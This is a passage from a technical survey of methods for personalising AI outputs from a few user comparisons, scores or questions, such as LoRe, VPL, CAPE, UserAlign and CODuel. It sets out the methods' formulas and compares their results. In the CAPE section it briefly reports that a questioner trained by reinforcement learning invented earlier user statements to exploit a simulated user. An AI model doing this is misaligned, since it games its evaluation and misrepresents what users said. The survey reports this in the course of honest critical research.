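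The one test with real users had 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices from which the system learned, then 15 more between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to them. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, since the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But no volunteer saw answers adapted to somebody else or to the average user, so part of the 67% may reflect changes that almost everybody would have liked.

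*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) uses nearly the same factorisation. Its base functions are linear combinations of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each answer. The main difference is that each user's weights must be non-negative and add up to one, so a user's reward function is a weighted average of the base functions. If one base function rewards realism and another rewards colour, LoRe can describe someone who cares twice as much about colour as about realism, but not someone who dislikes realism. That would require a base function that rewards low realism, which LoRe will learn only if enough of the raters preferred low realism.

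LoRe did best on users who fit its assumptions, the simulated users of PersonalLLM, who are mixtures of ten reward models. With nine comparisons from each new user in the most diverse population, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of further choices and a pooled model 86.4%. On summaries of Reddit posts compared by 40 real annotators, LoRe reached 66.2% for new annotators and the pooled model 60.0%. But when each of the 20 training annotators supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, the pooled model rose to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%. Much of LoRe's lead with 100 comparisons may therefore have come from using scarce training data better rather than from personal weights. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe and 61.0% for the pooled model, but the preprocessing bug mentioned earlier casts doubt on these figures.

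### A subspace learned from short histories

Kausik and colleagues also assume that users differ in few directions, but they work with scores and can bound the regret. Each user's d-dimensional vector θ lies in a subspace with only k dimensions, so θ = Uz, where all users share the matrix U and each user has their own k numbers in z. They estimate U from offline data, and the online learner has to find z.

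The offline method, SOLD, has to separate real differences between users from the noise in their short histories. It splits each earlier user's history into odd and even steps and estimates the user's vector from each half. It then multiplies the two estimates to form a d × d matrix and averages these matrices over all users. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average, while the user's true taste is present in both halves and remains. With only one estimate per user, the noise would add variation in all d directions. After correcting for actions that the short histories don't cover, SOLD takes the k strongest directions of the average matrix as the subspace in which users differ. Because SOLD averages over users, a history can help find this subspace even when it is far too short to reveal that user's taste.

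With N earlier histories and T rounds with the new user, one of the paper's online algorithms has regret of at most the order of

min( d√T, k√T × (1 + √(dT/(kN))) )

A learner without earlier data would get a bound of d√T. If N is much larger than T, the bound with earlier data is close to k√T, as though the user's vector had only k entries. For d = 200, k = 18, N = 5,000 and T = 100, the formula gives a bound about 7.5 times lower than d√T. But the formula leaves out constants, which can be large enough to cancel the advantage if the earlier histories hardly cover some directions.

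That algorithm is too slow to run in practice. A faster one, ProBALL-UCB, at first searches only within the estimated subspace. Error in the subspace loses a little reward in every round, so the total loss grows in proportion to T, whereas the loss from learning in all d directions grows only with √T. The algorithm drops the subspace once the first loss would exceed the second. This eventually also helps a user who lies outside the subspace. However, the timing depends on how accurately the earlier data located the subspace and on which outputs the system has shown, not on evidence that this user doesn't fit.

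The guarantees also require that earlier users' tastes did not influence what they judged. Kausik and colleagues prove that without this condition, no method can find the subspace in some cases, even with unlimited data. Chatbot data often violate this condition because people write their own prompts and, as Kirk and colleagues noted, people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. Assigning prompts at random would be safer for learning how raters differ.

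Kausik and colleagues tested ProBALL-UCB on a task based on MovieLens film ratings, in which a system repeatedly recommended one of 20 films. ProBALL-UCB never did worse than a standard algorithm that had no earlier data, and with one setting it stayed ahead after it stopped using the subspace at around round 70. The users were only partly real, because the researchers fitted a low-dimensional model to the ratings and drew all the rewards from that model. The data therefore had the structure that the method assumes.

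### Groups of similar raters

Clustering assumes that users fall into groups with the same or nearly the same taste. Zhou and Brunskill's hidden types were an early example. In the MovieLens test, two algorithms that matched each user to one of 18 groups did slightly better than ProBALL-UCB in the first rounds. But most users didn't exactly match any group, and the algorithms could learn nothing more about a user after finding the nearest one, so their regret typically kept growing at a constant rate.

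*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* uses comparisons and doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Its algorithm estimates a vector for every user and a margin of error e for each estimate. It links users 1 and 2 only if

‖ϑ̂_1 − ϑ̂_2‖ < γ − α(e_1 + e_2)

where γ is the largest difference that the builder is willing to tolerate and α ≥ 1 sets the degree of caution. For the user whom the system wants to serve, it then fits one vector to the comparisons of that user and everyone directly linked to them.

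If γ = 0.5, α = 1 and two users' estimates are 0.1 apart, margins of 0.15 each make the right-hand side 0.2, and the algorithm links the users. With margins of 0.25 each, the right-hand side is zero, and no two estimates are close enough to link. A newcomer who has made five comparisons will have wide margins and probably no links, so this kind of clustering is poorly suited to the start of learning.

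A larger γ brings in more data but also more people with different tastes. Ignoring constants, the numerator of the paper's error bound is √d(1 + γ√N₁), where N₁ is the number of comparisons from users with different tastes. With γ = 0.1, 100 such comparisons double the numerator. The denominator grows with the information in the direction that the combined data cover worst, so adding raters who all judged the same kind of output may not reduce the error.

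A second algorithm therefore collects new comparisons from the user along the neglected directions. According to the paper's analysis, each new comparison can be worth up to d old ones when the old data are very unbalanced. In experiments on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, the gap between the algorithm's choices and the best possible ones was 87.6% smaller than for a method that learned only from new comparisons. But the algorithm collected new comparisons for 500 rounds, far more than most users would answer.

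### A starting point from which the user is easy to learn

The weights that best fit the raters as a pool aren't necessarily the weights from which a few comparisons lead quickly to a particular person's taste. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, search for such weights directly. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, has a weighted sum of base functions like PReF, and it adapts to a user with a gradient step from a shared starting vector θ_0:

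θ = θ_0 − α∇L(θ_0)

Here L measures how badly the weights predict the user's few comparisons, and α is the step size. Training treats each rater as a new user. The method takes the step using 10% of the rater's comparisons, tests the resulting weights on the other 90%, and then changes θ_0 and the base functions so that the weights *after* the step would have predicted that 90% better. The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique. A short step from θ_0 works much like a prior centred on θ_0, with a smaller α corresponding to a more confident prior.

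The training gives extra weight to raters whose preferences the model still predicts badly after the step, so unusual raters influence the starting point out of proportion to their number. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for new users from 64.5% to 64.9%. Meta-learning had a larger effect, since training the weights separately for each user reduced accuracy to 63.1%. Using more than two base functions had no noticeable effect.

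### Models that read the user's history

Another group of methods fits nothing at all when a user arrives. A network has learned from the raters how to turn a history of choices into predictions, and the system simply gives it the new user's history. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder converts the user's comparisons D into a code z, and a shared reward model scores each answer with the help of the code:

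r(x, a) = R(e(x, a), z), with z = Q(D)

where e(x, a) is a numerical description of the prompt and answer. Offline training fits both R and the encoder Q.

VPL learns quickly from a user's first few answers but gains little from more. On the simulated Attributes users, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after both 10 and 20. PReF's win rate rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. Bose and colleagues saw the same pattern and found that VPL's codes barely changed as they added comparisons. Fitting a logistic regression uses every new answer, whereas an encoder uses new answers only if it learned to do so in training.

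The Preference Pretrained Transformer, which Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, does without a reward model as well. It adapts a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator itself on comparisons. For K groups of raters, the training minimises the average over groups of

−log σ( τ log [M(a | x, H) / π(a | x)] − τ log [M(b | x, H) / π(b | x)] )

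The group preferred a to b, and H contains other choices from the same group. M is the model being trained, π is the reference model, and σ converts a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. To lower this loss, M must make the preferred answer more probable relative to the reference model. Groups disagree about which answer is better, so M can do this only by inferring from H what kind of person is choosing. With a new user, the system adds each choice to H and leaves M unchanged.

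Lau and colleagues tested the idea without a language model, using three simulated groups of users and four possible answers over 15 turns. Their transformer earned more reward than a baseline that blended three separately trained models, including for users whose rewards mixed those of the three groups. The result shows that the loss can teach a small network to adapt, but it provides little evidence about real conversations.

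FSPO (Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a successor for language models. Cai and colleagues describe it as combining meta-learning with DPO to change how the model generates text, not how a reward model scores it. Singh and colleagues trained on synthetic preferences, and claim in their paper's title that the method personalises effectively to real users.

### The methods on the same real raters

Cai and colleagues reran several of these methods on PRISM and on the Reddit summaries. The table gives accuracy for people who were not in the training data but supplied some comparisons of their own (50 each for Reddit). The two Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each training annotator supplied. Group preference optimisation (GPO) is another method that takes the user's earlier choices as input.

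| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per annotator | Reddit, 150 per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The large differences between methods on simulated users almost disappear on PRISM, where LoRe, VPL and GPO all failed to beat the pooled model. LoRe scored 63.1%, much closer to the 61% that Eldagla and colleagues measured than to the 71.0% reported in the LoRe paper.

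Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model on all three tests, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the bottom row. That row uses answer embeddings from a newer reward model, while most of the competing methods used an older one. With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with the newer embeddings as statistically significant.

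It is also unclear how much of this advantage comes from adapting to each user. On PRISM, the method takes one step with a learning rate of 0.001. With Adam, the optimiser that Cai and colleagues name, a first step changes each weight by about 0.001. Whether such a small change reorders many answers depends on the scale of the base functions. Accuracy did rise when users supplied more comparisons, which suggests some adaptation. Testing each user with someone else's adapted weights would show how much of the advantage depends on it.

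### Data, cost and users who don't fit

The methods also differ in what they require from raters and users, and in what happens when a user's taste doesn't fit the learned pattern.

| Method | Data from raters | Work for each new user | User outside the pattern | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Several raters judging the same pairs; 100 comparisons each in one simulation | Fit about six weights to 10–20 answers | Can't learn tastes that the base functions miss | Simulated users, then 28 volunteers |
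| LoRe | About 4 to 150 comparisons each | Fit one weight per base function | Also limited to mixtures of base functions | Simulated users and real raters |
| Latent-bandit subspace | 5,000 histories of 20 or 50 scores | Learn k numbers, later all d | Learns in every direction after dropping the subspace | Simulated rewards, partly based on real film ratings |
| Clustering | Enough to estimate each rater's vector separately | Find similar raters and refit one vector | Finds no similar raters and learns alone | Synthetic data and Reddit summaries |
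| Meta Reward Modeling | A few comparisons each on PRISM, 100 or 150 on Reddit | Take one gradient step on two weights | Same limit as PReF, and stays close to the starting point | Real raters |
| Preference Pretrained Transformer | Sequences of 15 comparisons, labelled by group | Fit nothing, but process the history with every request | Has no explicit fallback | Three simulated groups |

The differences in computation and storage per user are small compared with what training a separate model for each user would require. PReF, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling store a handful of numbers for each user. A model that reads a user's history needs no fitting, but 20 comparisons between pairs of 200-word answers would add 8,000 words to every request unless the system compresses them.

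The limits on unusual users are more serious, because more feedback doesn't always remove them. If PReF's base functions describe length and formality, a user who cares about humour can answer 1,000 questions without the system learning it. The hierarchical prior offers a way round this. The system can keep the full set of features and allow large differences in the directions where the raters differed and small ones everywhere else:

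θ ~ N(m, USUᵀ + ε²I)

The columns of U are the learned directions, S holds the raters' variances and covariances along them, and ε is the prior's standard deviation in all other directions. Suppose again that a score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Along a direction in which people differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, one score moves the estimate about halfway to the user's value. In any other direction, moving the estimate that far takes about 25 scores if ε = 0.1, and the estimate never moves if ε = 0. This prior has only one peak, so if the raters form separate groups, a mixture of several normal distributions, such as Puech and colleagues use, would describe them better.

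Choosing ε is difficult because the raters provide the least evidence about users who differ from all of them. A rough way to test a value of ε is to set aside the most unusual raters and check how many scores the system needs to learn their tastes. This test can't reveal a taste that none of the raters had, or one that the features don't describe at all.

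## Choosing what to show the user and learning from each answer

A prior built from the raters leaves the system more certain about some of the user's weights than about others. To learn the less certain ones, the system needs a kind of feedback that the user can give reliably and a rule for choosing what to show in each round.

### Scores, comparisons and direct questions

Suppose again that the user in the cat example has either the raters' weights, (2, 1), or the weights (1, 2). The photograph's expected score is 2.0 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, one score for the photograph moves the log-odds between the two vectors towards the truth by 0.7² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.98 on average. If the user instead chooses between the photograph and the watercolour by the Bradley-Terry rule, the average movement is

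0.7β × (2P − 1)

where β is now the user's own consistency and P is the probability that they pick the picture they would score higher. This comes to 0.24 for β = 1 and 3.3 for β = 5. One score is therefore worth about four choices by an erratic user, but one choice by a consistent user is worth more than three scores. The two signals are about equally informative when the user picks the better-suited picture 82% of the time.

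This calculation assumes that the system has the right estimate of how harshly the user scores. A user with the raters' taste who takes 0.7 off every score would give the photograph 1.3, the same score the system predicts for someone who prefers the watercolour. Having the user score both pictures removes this ambiguity, because the harshness cancels in the difference. A user who becomes harsher during the session is a bigger problem, since the system can wrongly attribute the change to a difference between early and late pictures.

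Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, but they can depend on the order of the two outputs. In the tutoring experiment by Puech and colleagues, the language model that simulated students was biased towards whichever answer came first, choosing it 56% to 62% of the time when the choice would otherwise have been even. Showing the outputs in random order prevents this bias from favouring one style, but it still adds noise. The bias may be weaker or stronger in people.

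A direct question such as "Should it look like a photograph or a painting?" can immediately reveal a reversed weight without showing the user a picture they may dislike. However, the user must have a preference and be able to describe it. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 criteria relevant to each task, and they answered most other questions by saying they had no strong preference. The same paper cites PrefDisco, a large evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic one. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* that putting complex tastes into words is difficult and imprecise, so they ask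 users for comparisons.

None of these three teams compared the signals on the same people, and none tested numerical scores of outputs, which warmPref-PS uses. The same person's scores and choices can disagree, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A builder who is unsure which signal to use should probably run a small trial that measures how well each one predicts later choices, relative to the time the user spends giving it.

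### When to give up some reward for information

Showing the likely favourite is sometimes enough, because the user's reaction to it is also informative. But the favourite can be a compromise that everyone likes equally. Suppose the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally probable, and the generator has produced a better tinted photograph, with 0.6 for realism and 0.6 for colour. Both vectors give this photograph the same score, so the user's reaction to it wouldn't help determine which vector is theirs.

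| Picture | Score under (2, 1) | Score under (1, 2) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Better tinted photograph | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Watercolour | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.35 |

A greedy system always shows the picture with the lowest expected regret, which here is the tinted photograph. The user's score averages 1.8 whichever vector is true, so the system learns nothing and has an expected regret of 0.2 in every round. Showing the photograph instead adds 0.15 to the expected regret for that round but separates the two types of user. If one reaction revealed the type for certain, showing the photograph would be better even with just one more round to come, since the total expected regret would be 0.35 instead of 0.4.

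When scores are noisy, the test takes more rounds to make up for the regret it adds. The system should abandon the compromise only when one vector has a probability above 71%. After one score for the photograph, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, it switches to the right picture 52% of the time, switches to the wrong one 9% of the time and keeps the compromise otherwise. Its expected regret falls from 0.20 to 0.14 per round, so it needs at least three more rounds to recover the 0.15 added by the test. The value of the test therefore depends on how long the user will stay, and a user who wants a single picture should usually get the compromise.

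Posterior sampling doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, and it never shows the tinted photograph, the compromise, because that isn't the best picture under either vector. It works well over hundreds of rounds, since the system soon learns the user's type, but it can perform poorly in a short session.

Sometimes the system can ask all its questions before it delivers anything. It then needs to consider only the user's effort and the quality of the final output. The next two methods work this way.

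### Asking about preferences before answering

CAPE, first called Pep, was developed by Bose and colleagues, some of whom also developed LoRe. It asks the user five direct questions about how they want a task answered, then predicts their position on every criterion. A language model uses these predictions to write the answer.

CAPE learns offline which preferences tend to occur together. It trains on complete profiles, which record each earlier user's position on all the relevant criteria. A builder who has only an offline preference dataset would first have to infer such profiles or collect them separately. For each of 15 criteria, CAPE fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the user's preferred level from their answers about the other 14. The regressions across all four test domains have only about 12,000 parameters. They stay fixed for a new user, and each answer updates the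 predictions for all the criteria the system hasn't asked about.

One rule for selecting questions chooses the criterion c whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the others:

gain(c) = Σ (variance of c′ now − expected variance of c′ after the answer about c)

where the sum runs over every other criterion c′. Suppose a question about tone would reduce the variance for humour, formality and storytelling by 0.2 each. Its gain is 0.6. A question about British spelling has a gain of zero if spelling is unrelated to everything else, even if the system has no idea which spelling the user prefers. A simpler rule, which always asks about the most uncertain criterion, might ask about spelling first.

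In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both users about conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly wants it about humour, and the user who strongly rejects it about formal definitions. In five questions, it finds all three of each user's actual preferences.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. A language model judged how well each answer matched the user's preferences. On their scale, a generic answer scores 0% and an answer written with the user's full profile scores 100%.

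| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| No questions, population's average profile | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

The paper highlights CAPE's average of 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for the questioner trained by reinforcement learning. But using the population's average profile without asking any questions scored 75.5% and beat the trained questioner in three of the four domains, so CAPE's five questions added about 5 points. Most of CAPE's lead over a generic answer came from knowing what people usually want.

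The choice of questions made little difference. On the judge's raw scale, which goes up to 5, asking random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection rule in every domain. Bose and colleagues estimate that choosing questions carefully saves one question in six. The learned correlations mattered much more. Without them, predictions improved only slowly on the population average, however many questions the system asked.

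These results depend on simulated users who answer briefly and consistently. Bose and colleagues also tried a more cooperative simulated user, who elaborated on each answer. The questioner trained by reinforcement learning then invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. A questioner can therefore score well by exploiting the simulator, so tests with real users would be needed to confirm that CAPE's questions help.

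### Finding the best output in a fixed pool

UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, first generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for the user's request. It then shows the user pairs from the pool until it can select one output. Because it uses no data from other people, it shows how far a system can get with one person's comparisons.

UserAlign keeps a set of preference vectors that could still be the user's. It assumes the user answers without error, so each choice rules out every vector that would have led to the opposite choice. In the cat example, the photograph and the watercolour differ by (0.7, −0.7). If the user picks the watercolour, UserAlign removes all vectors with more weight on realism than on colour, including the raters' (2, 1).

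UserAlign next shows the user a favourite and a challenger. The favourite is the output that scores highest under the vector that best fits the answers so far. The challenger is the output that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any remaining vector. When this margin falls below a threshold, UserAlign stops and returns the favourite. A higher threshold means fewer questions but a greater risk of missing a better output.

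With a threshold of zero, UserAlign needed an average of 19 to 21 comparisons for pools of 20 texts and 49 for pools of 40 images. Simulated users preferred its selected outputs to the generator's ordinary answer in 95% to 100% of cases. But if users really answered without error, a simple knockout tournament would find the best of 20 texts in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 images in 39, without a preference vector. Modeling the user's taste is therefore useful only if the system stops earlier or the pool is larger. For food recommendations, for example, a higher threshold reduced the average to about 11 comparisons, and the selected text still won every time.

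Pădurean and colleagues also tried a pool of 1,000 food recommendations, for which a knockout would take 999 comparisons. After 10 comparisons, the text UserAlign selected beat the ordinary answer 91% of the time, compared with 76% when the system learned from random pairs. But a text drawn at random from the pool won 52% of the time, so many others were presumably good enough to win, and the result doesn't show that UserAlign had found the best of the 1,000.

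Much of UserAlign's speed comes from assuming that the user's answers contain no errors. With a threshold of zero, a version that allows for errors hadn't reached its stopping point after 199 comparisons. But a user who picks the preferred output 97% of the time has a 46% chance of making at least one error in 20 comparisons, and an error can rule out the user's true vector. If the answers rule out every vector, UserAlign falls back on the one that fits them best. This fallback doesn't help when an error is consistent with the other answers.

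Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 participants recruited online. Some played a character described to them, and others chose by their own taste. The table shows how often the selected output beat the ordinary answer at the end of the session, after 10 comparisons for food and 20 for images.

| Selection method | Food, playing a character | Food, own taste | Images, playing a character | Images, own taste |
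|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output | 44.2% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 42.3% |
| Learning from random pairs | 78.3% | 76.7% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 89.2% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 82.4% |

Even comparisons of random pairs greatly improved the output, so a person's comparisons contain a lot of useful information about a single request. The advantage of choosing the pairs is less certain. When people judged by their own taste, it was 3.2 points for images, well within the statistical noise, and 9.1 points for food, about 1.8 standard errors. In both domains, the advantage was larger when participants played a character, perhaps because a short description produces more consistent choices than a real person's taste. Experiments with simulated characters may exaggerate the benefit in the same way.

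UserAlign also starts each new request with no prior knowledge of the user's preferences. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using a person's earlier choices to reduce the number of questions. A prior learned from other people could do the same for a first request, but the system would have to weigh each answer against that prior instead of treating it as certain. Otherwise, one mistaken answer could still override everything the system had learned from the raters.

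### CODuel: learning from one session to the next

CODuel, a system by Puech and colleagues, can't ask about a student's preferences in advance. It has to answer each of the student's 24 questions in two of six teaching styles. Both answers count towards the regret, so an unsuitable answer adds to it even if it is informative.

CODuel learns from the students' choices between the two answers rather than from scores. It uses earlier students' completed sessions in place of an offline preference dataset. Unlike a fixed dataset, these sessions contain only pairs that the system selected to show.

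Each style has seven features for a given question, and a student's vector θ has one weight for each. Six features indicate which style it is, so their weights can represent a constant liking for worked examples or rigorous proofs. The seventh is an automatic rating of how well the style suits the question, based on the question's wording and made before the system writes any answer. Because this rating changes with the question, the same student can prefer a proof for one question and numbered steps for another.

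After n completed sessions, the prior for the next student is a mixture:

θ ~ w N(0, vI) + (1 − w) [π₁ N(μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂ N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …]

Each learned component in brackets describes a pattern among earlier students and has its own centre, spread and share of the population. CODuel refits these components after every session and allows up to 16. The first component is broad and centred on zero, so the model still gives some probability to a student unlike any before. Its weight w can't fall below 20/(20 + n), which is 50% after 20 sessions and 20% after 80.

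During a session, each choice shifts and narrows every component of the belief and gives more weight to the components that predicted the choice well. Suppose one component has a weight of 70% and gives a student an 80% chance of choosing a worked example over a proof. A second has a weight of 30% and gives a 20% chance. If the student chooses the proof, the update multiplies each weight by the probability its component gave to that choice, which yields 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Dividing each product by their sum raises the second component's weight from 30% to 63%.

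CODuel then chooses the next pair by looking one step ahead. For each of the 15 possible pairs it calculates

J = expected regret now + h × expected regret per later question

where h is the number of questions left in the session. To get the second term, the system imagines each of the two possible choices, updates the weights of the components, and finds the pairs that it would then show for up to 16 recent questions. It averages over the two choices according to how likely they are and shows the pair with the lowest J. This is the calculation from the example of the tinted photograph, applied to pairs. In the last round h is zero, so the rule becomes greedy.

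Finally, CODuel has a gate that decides whether to use the population at all. A second learner runs alongside, starts from the broad prior and learns each student alone. Before every choice, both learners predict it. For each completed session i, the system adds up

ℓ_i = Σ log [population learner's probability of the choice / lone learner's probability of the choice]

If the student makes a choice to which the population learner gave 70% and the lone learner 60%, ℓ_i rises by 0.15. If those probabilities are swapped, it falls by 0.15. The gate opens once at least eight sessions are complete and the average ℓ_i is more than half a standard error above zero. The system repeats this check after every session. While the gate is closed, the lone learner chooses the pairs.

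### A test with simulated students

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of simulated students, with topics and students they hadn't used to design it. Each group had 350 arrivals. Those in the first group followed only eight written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline. The second group, Composite, had 350 distinct students built from seven traits, including tone and answer length. Students in the third, Quirky, also had two oddities each, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

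The score is the share of avoidable regret that a method removes:

score = 100 × (R_random − R) / (R_random − G)

R is the method's regret, R_random is the regret from showing random pairs, and G is the unavoidable regret from having to show a second-best answer beside the best one.

| Method | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
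| HierTS, which learns a population mean | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| COLDB, which groups similar users | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel without transfer between students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Best weights for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Comparing a method with random pairs shows only whether it has learned something. The version without transfer learns from each student's choices alone, so comparing CODuel with it shows how much learning from other students helped. CODuel had 23% to 26% less avoidable regret than this version over the whole run. This advantage grew from 14–16% in the first quarter of arrivals to 27–31% in the last, as one would expect if it came from the completed sessions.

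The last row is an oracle, which is given the best weights for each student from the start. No system that uses CODuel's features and one fixed vector per student could do better. CODuel achieved only 54% to 57% of the oracle's score, so there was plenty left to learn. Knowing each student's best pair of styles and showing it for all 24 questions would also have easily beaten CODuel.

The methods that learn a population mean did worse on the eight profiles than learning each student alone, but better on Composite and Quirky. This is probably because students in the eight profiles had less in common. Tastes common to everyone accounted for only 7% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 13% in the other two groups, while differences between the profiles accounted for 50%. Puech and colleagues suggest that a prior centred on the mean pulled the estimates of students' preferences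 towards a taste that few of them had.

The spread around the mean mattered for CODuel too. Replacing its mixture with a single narrow component, which treats all students as nearly alike, raised avoidable regret by 30% on the eight profiles and by 9% to 12% on the other groups. A single normal distribution with a learned spread did 7% worse than the mixture on the eight profiles but slightly better on Composite and Quirky. A mixture therefore seems useful mainly when the same types recur. For tastes with a single peak, like the LAPIS raters' taste for abstract art, a single normal distribution may be enough.

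### How much the selection rule mattered

Looking ahead brought no clear gain over the greedy rule, which always shows the pair with the lowest expected regret. Looking ahead reduced avoidable regret by about 4% on the eight profiles, increased it slightly on Composite and made no clear difference on Quirky. This may be because the student always sees two answers. When the system is unsure of a student's type, the two most promising styles often appeal to different types, so even the greedy rule produces an informative comparison.

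Puech and colleagues also tried replacing the lookahead with posterior sampling, which draws one component and shows the pair that scores highest under it. Avoidable regret on the development students rose by 22%. Even when they gave the system those students' true profiles, posterior sampling had about 25% more avoidable regret than the greedy rule. If the drawn component is wrong, both answers may be unsuitable, and a session of 24 questions leaves little time to benefit from what the system learns.

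This matters for warmPref-PS, which also uses posterior sampling, although it shows one output per round and learns from scores. It also complicates the comparison with HierTS, which uses both posterior sampling and a different prior, so part of its poor result may come from how it selects pairs rather than from learning only the population's mean.

The evidence on careful question selection is therefore mixed. CAPE and CODuel gained little from it, while UserAlign and PReF gained a lot with simulated users. Some of the difference may come from how many of the available questions are uninformative. Almost any pair of six deliberately different teaching styles is informative, but two texts drawn at random from a large pool may not differ in any way the user cares about.

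### What simulated students leave open

Puech and colleagues used the same language model to choose between answers on the students' behalf and to supply the preferences for calculating regret. CODuel still came first when they replaced this model with another, so the result doesn't depend on that particular model. But the only human check was the small comparison described earlier with two of the paper's authors, one of whom had written the student profiles.

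Some profiles also match the available tutoring styles unusually well. The humanities graduate student learns by being asked what an idea means, and one of the six tutors teaches by asking leading questions. That tutor was the best choice for this student on 97% of questions. CODuel scored 61 for this profile but only 29 for the student retaking the course. Real users' preferences probably match a system's options less closely.

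The experiment measured which answers the simulated students preferred, not whether the answers would help a person learn. Puech and colleagues also give no bound on CODuel's regret, and they assume that a student's preferences stay the same throughout a session.

### Testing with users who have nothing in common

Puech and colleagues also tested whether sharing information between users can do harm. They simulated a null population of 300 users whose preference vectors were drawn independently from the same broad distribution, so earlier users revealed nothing useful about later ones. Without its gate, CODuel had 13% more avoidable regret than learning each user's preferences separately. With the gate, the difference was 0.3%, within the noise. The other methods that shared information between users had 48% to 207% more avoidable regret than learning separately.

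In a second null test, the researchers shuffled the style labels separately for each development student, so a liking for proofs in one student might become a liking for cheat-sheets in another. CODuel stayed within 1% of the lone learner with or without the gate, a less dramatic result than in the first test. On the three main groups, removing the gate made no clear difference in two and reduced avoidable regret by 1.5% in Composite. Using the gate therefore sacrifices little performance, but the evidence that it prevents serious harm comes from one artificial population.

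Puech and colleagues also tried something close to a warm start, but it transferred poorly to new people. They gave a system the exact choice probabilities of the eight development students and had it infer which of them each student resembled. It scored 54 on new topics with the same students, but only 23 to 33 on new students. With the eight new profiles, it did worse than learning each student separately.

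A builder who has an offline preference dataset could still adapt CODuel by treating each rater's comparisons as a completed session, so that the mixture is ready for the first user. But the gate should count only real users' sessions, because predicting other raters' choices doesn't show that the raters resemble the users. Puech and colleagues did not test this version, and the system would need some rule for the first eight users, when the gate has too few sessions to work.

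The gate also can't protect one unusual user, because it averages over completed sessions. If the population's data help nine users in ten, the gate stays open for the tenth as well. That user has to rely on the broad component of the prior, whose weight may be as low as 5% by the 350th arrival.

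## Limiting the damage when the user differs from the raters

The raters' data can leave an unusual user worse off than if the system had never used it. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows this negative transfer with only two options and a small disagreement. Suppose the raters and the user all score a photograph 0.5, but the raters score a watercolour 0.4 and the user scores it 0.6. Every score is exact, and each rater scores both pictures.

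The system pools all the scores. In each round t it calculates an upper confidence bound for each picture, which is an optimistic estimate of its score, and shows the picture with the higher bound:

upper bound = average score + 2√(ln t / number of scores)

The second term is an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as a picture collects scores. With 100 raters, the photograph starts 0.1 ahead, so the system shows it. Each showing slightly reduces the photograph's allowance, until the watercolour's allowance is 0.1 larger and the watercolour overtakes it. That takes 74 showings, which add 7.4 to the regret. A system that used the same rule but ignored the raters would show the photograph only about 32 times in those 74 rounds.

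| Raters | Photographs before the first watercolour | Regret with the raters' data | Regret without them, over the same rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 7.4 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | about 3,900 | about 390 | about 80 |
| 2,000 | about 21,500 | about 2,150 | about 190 |

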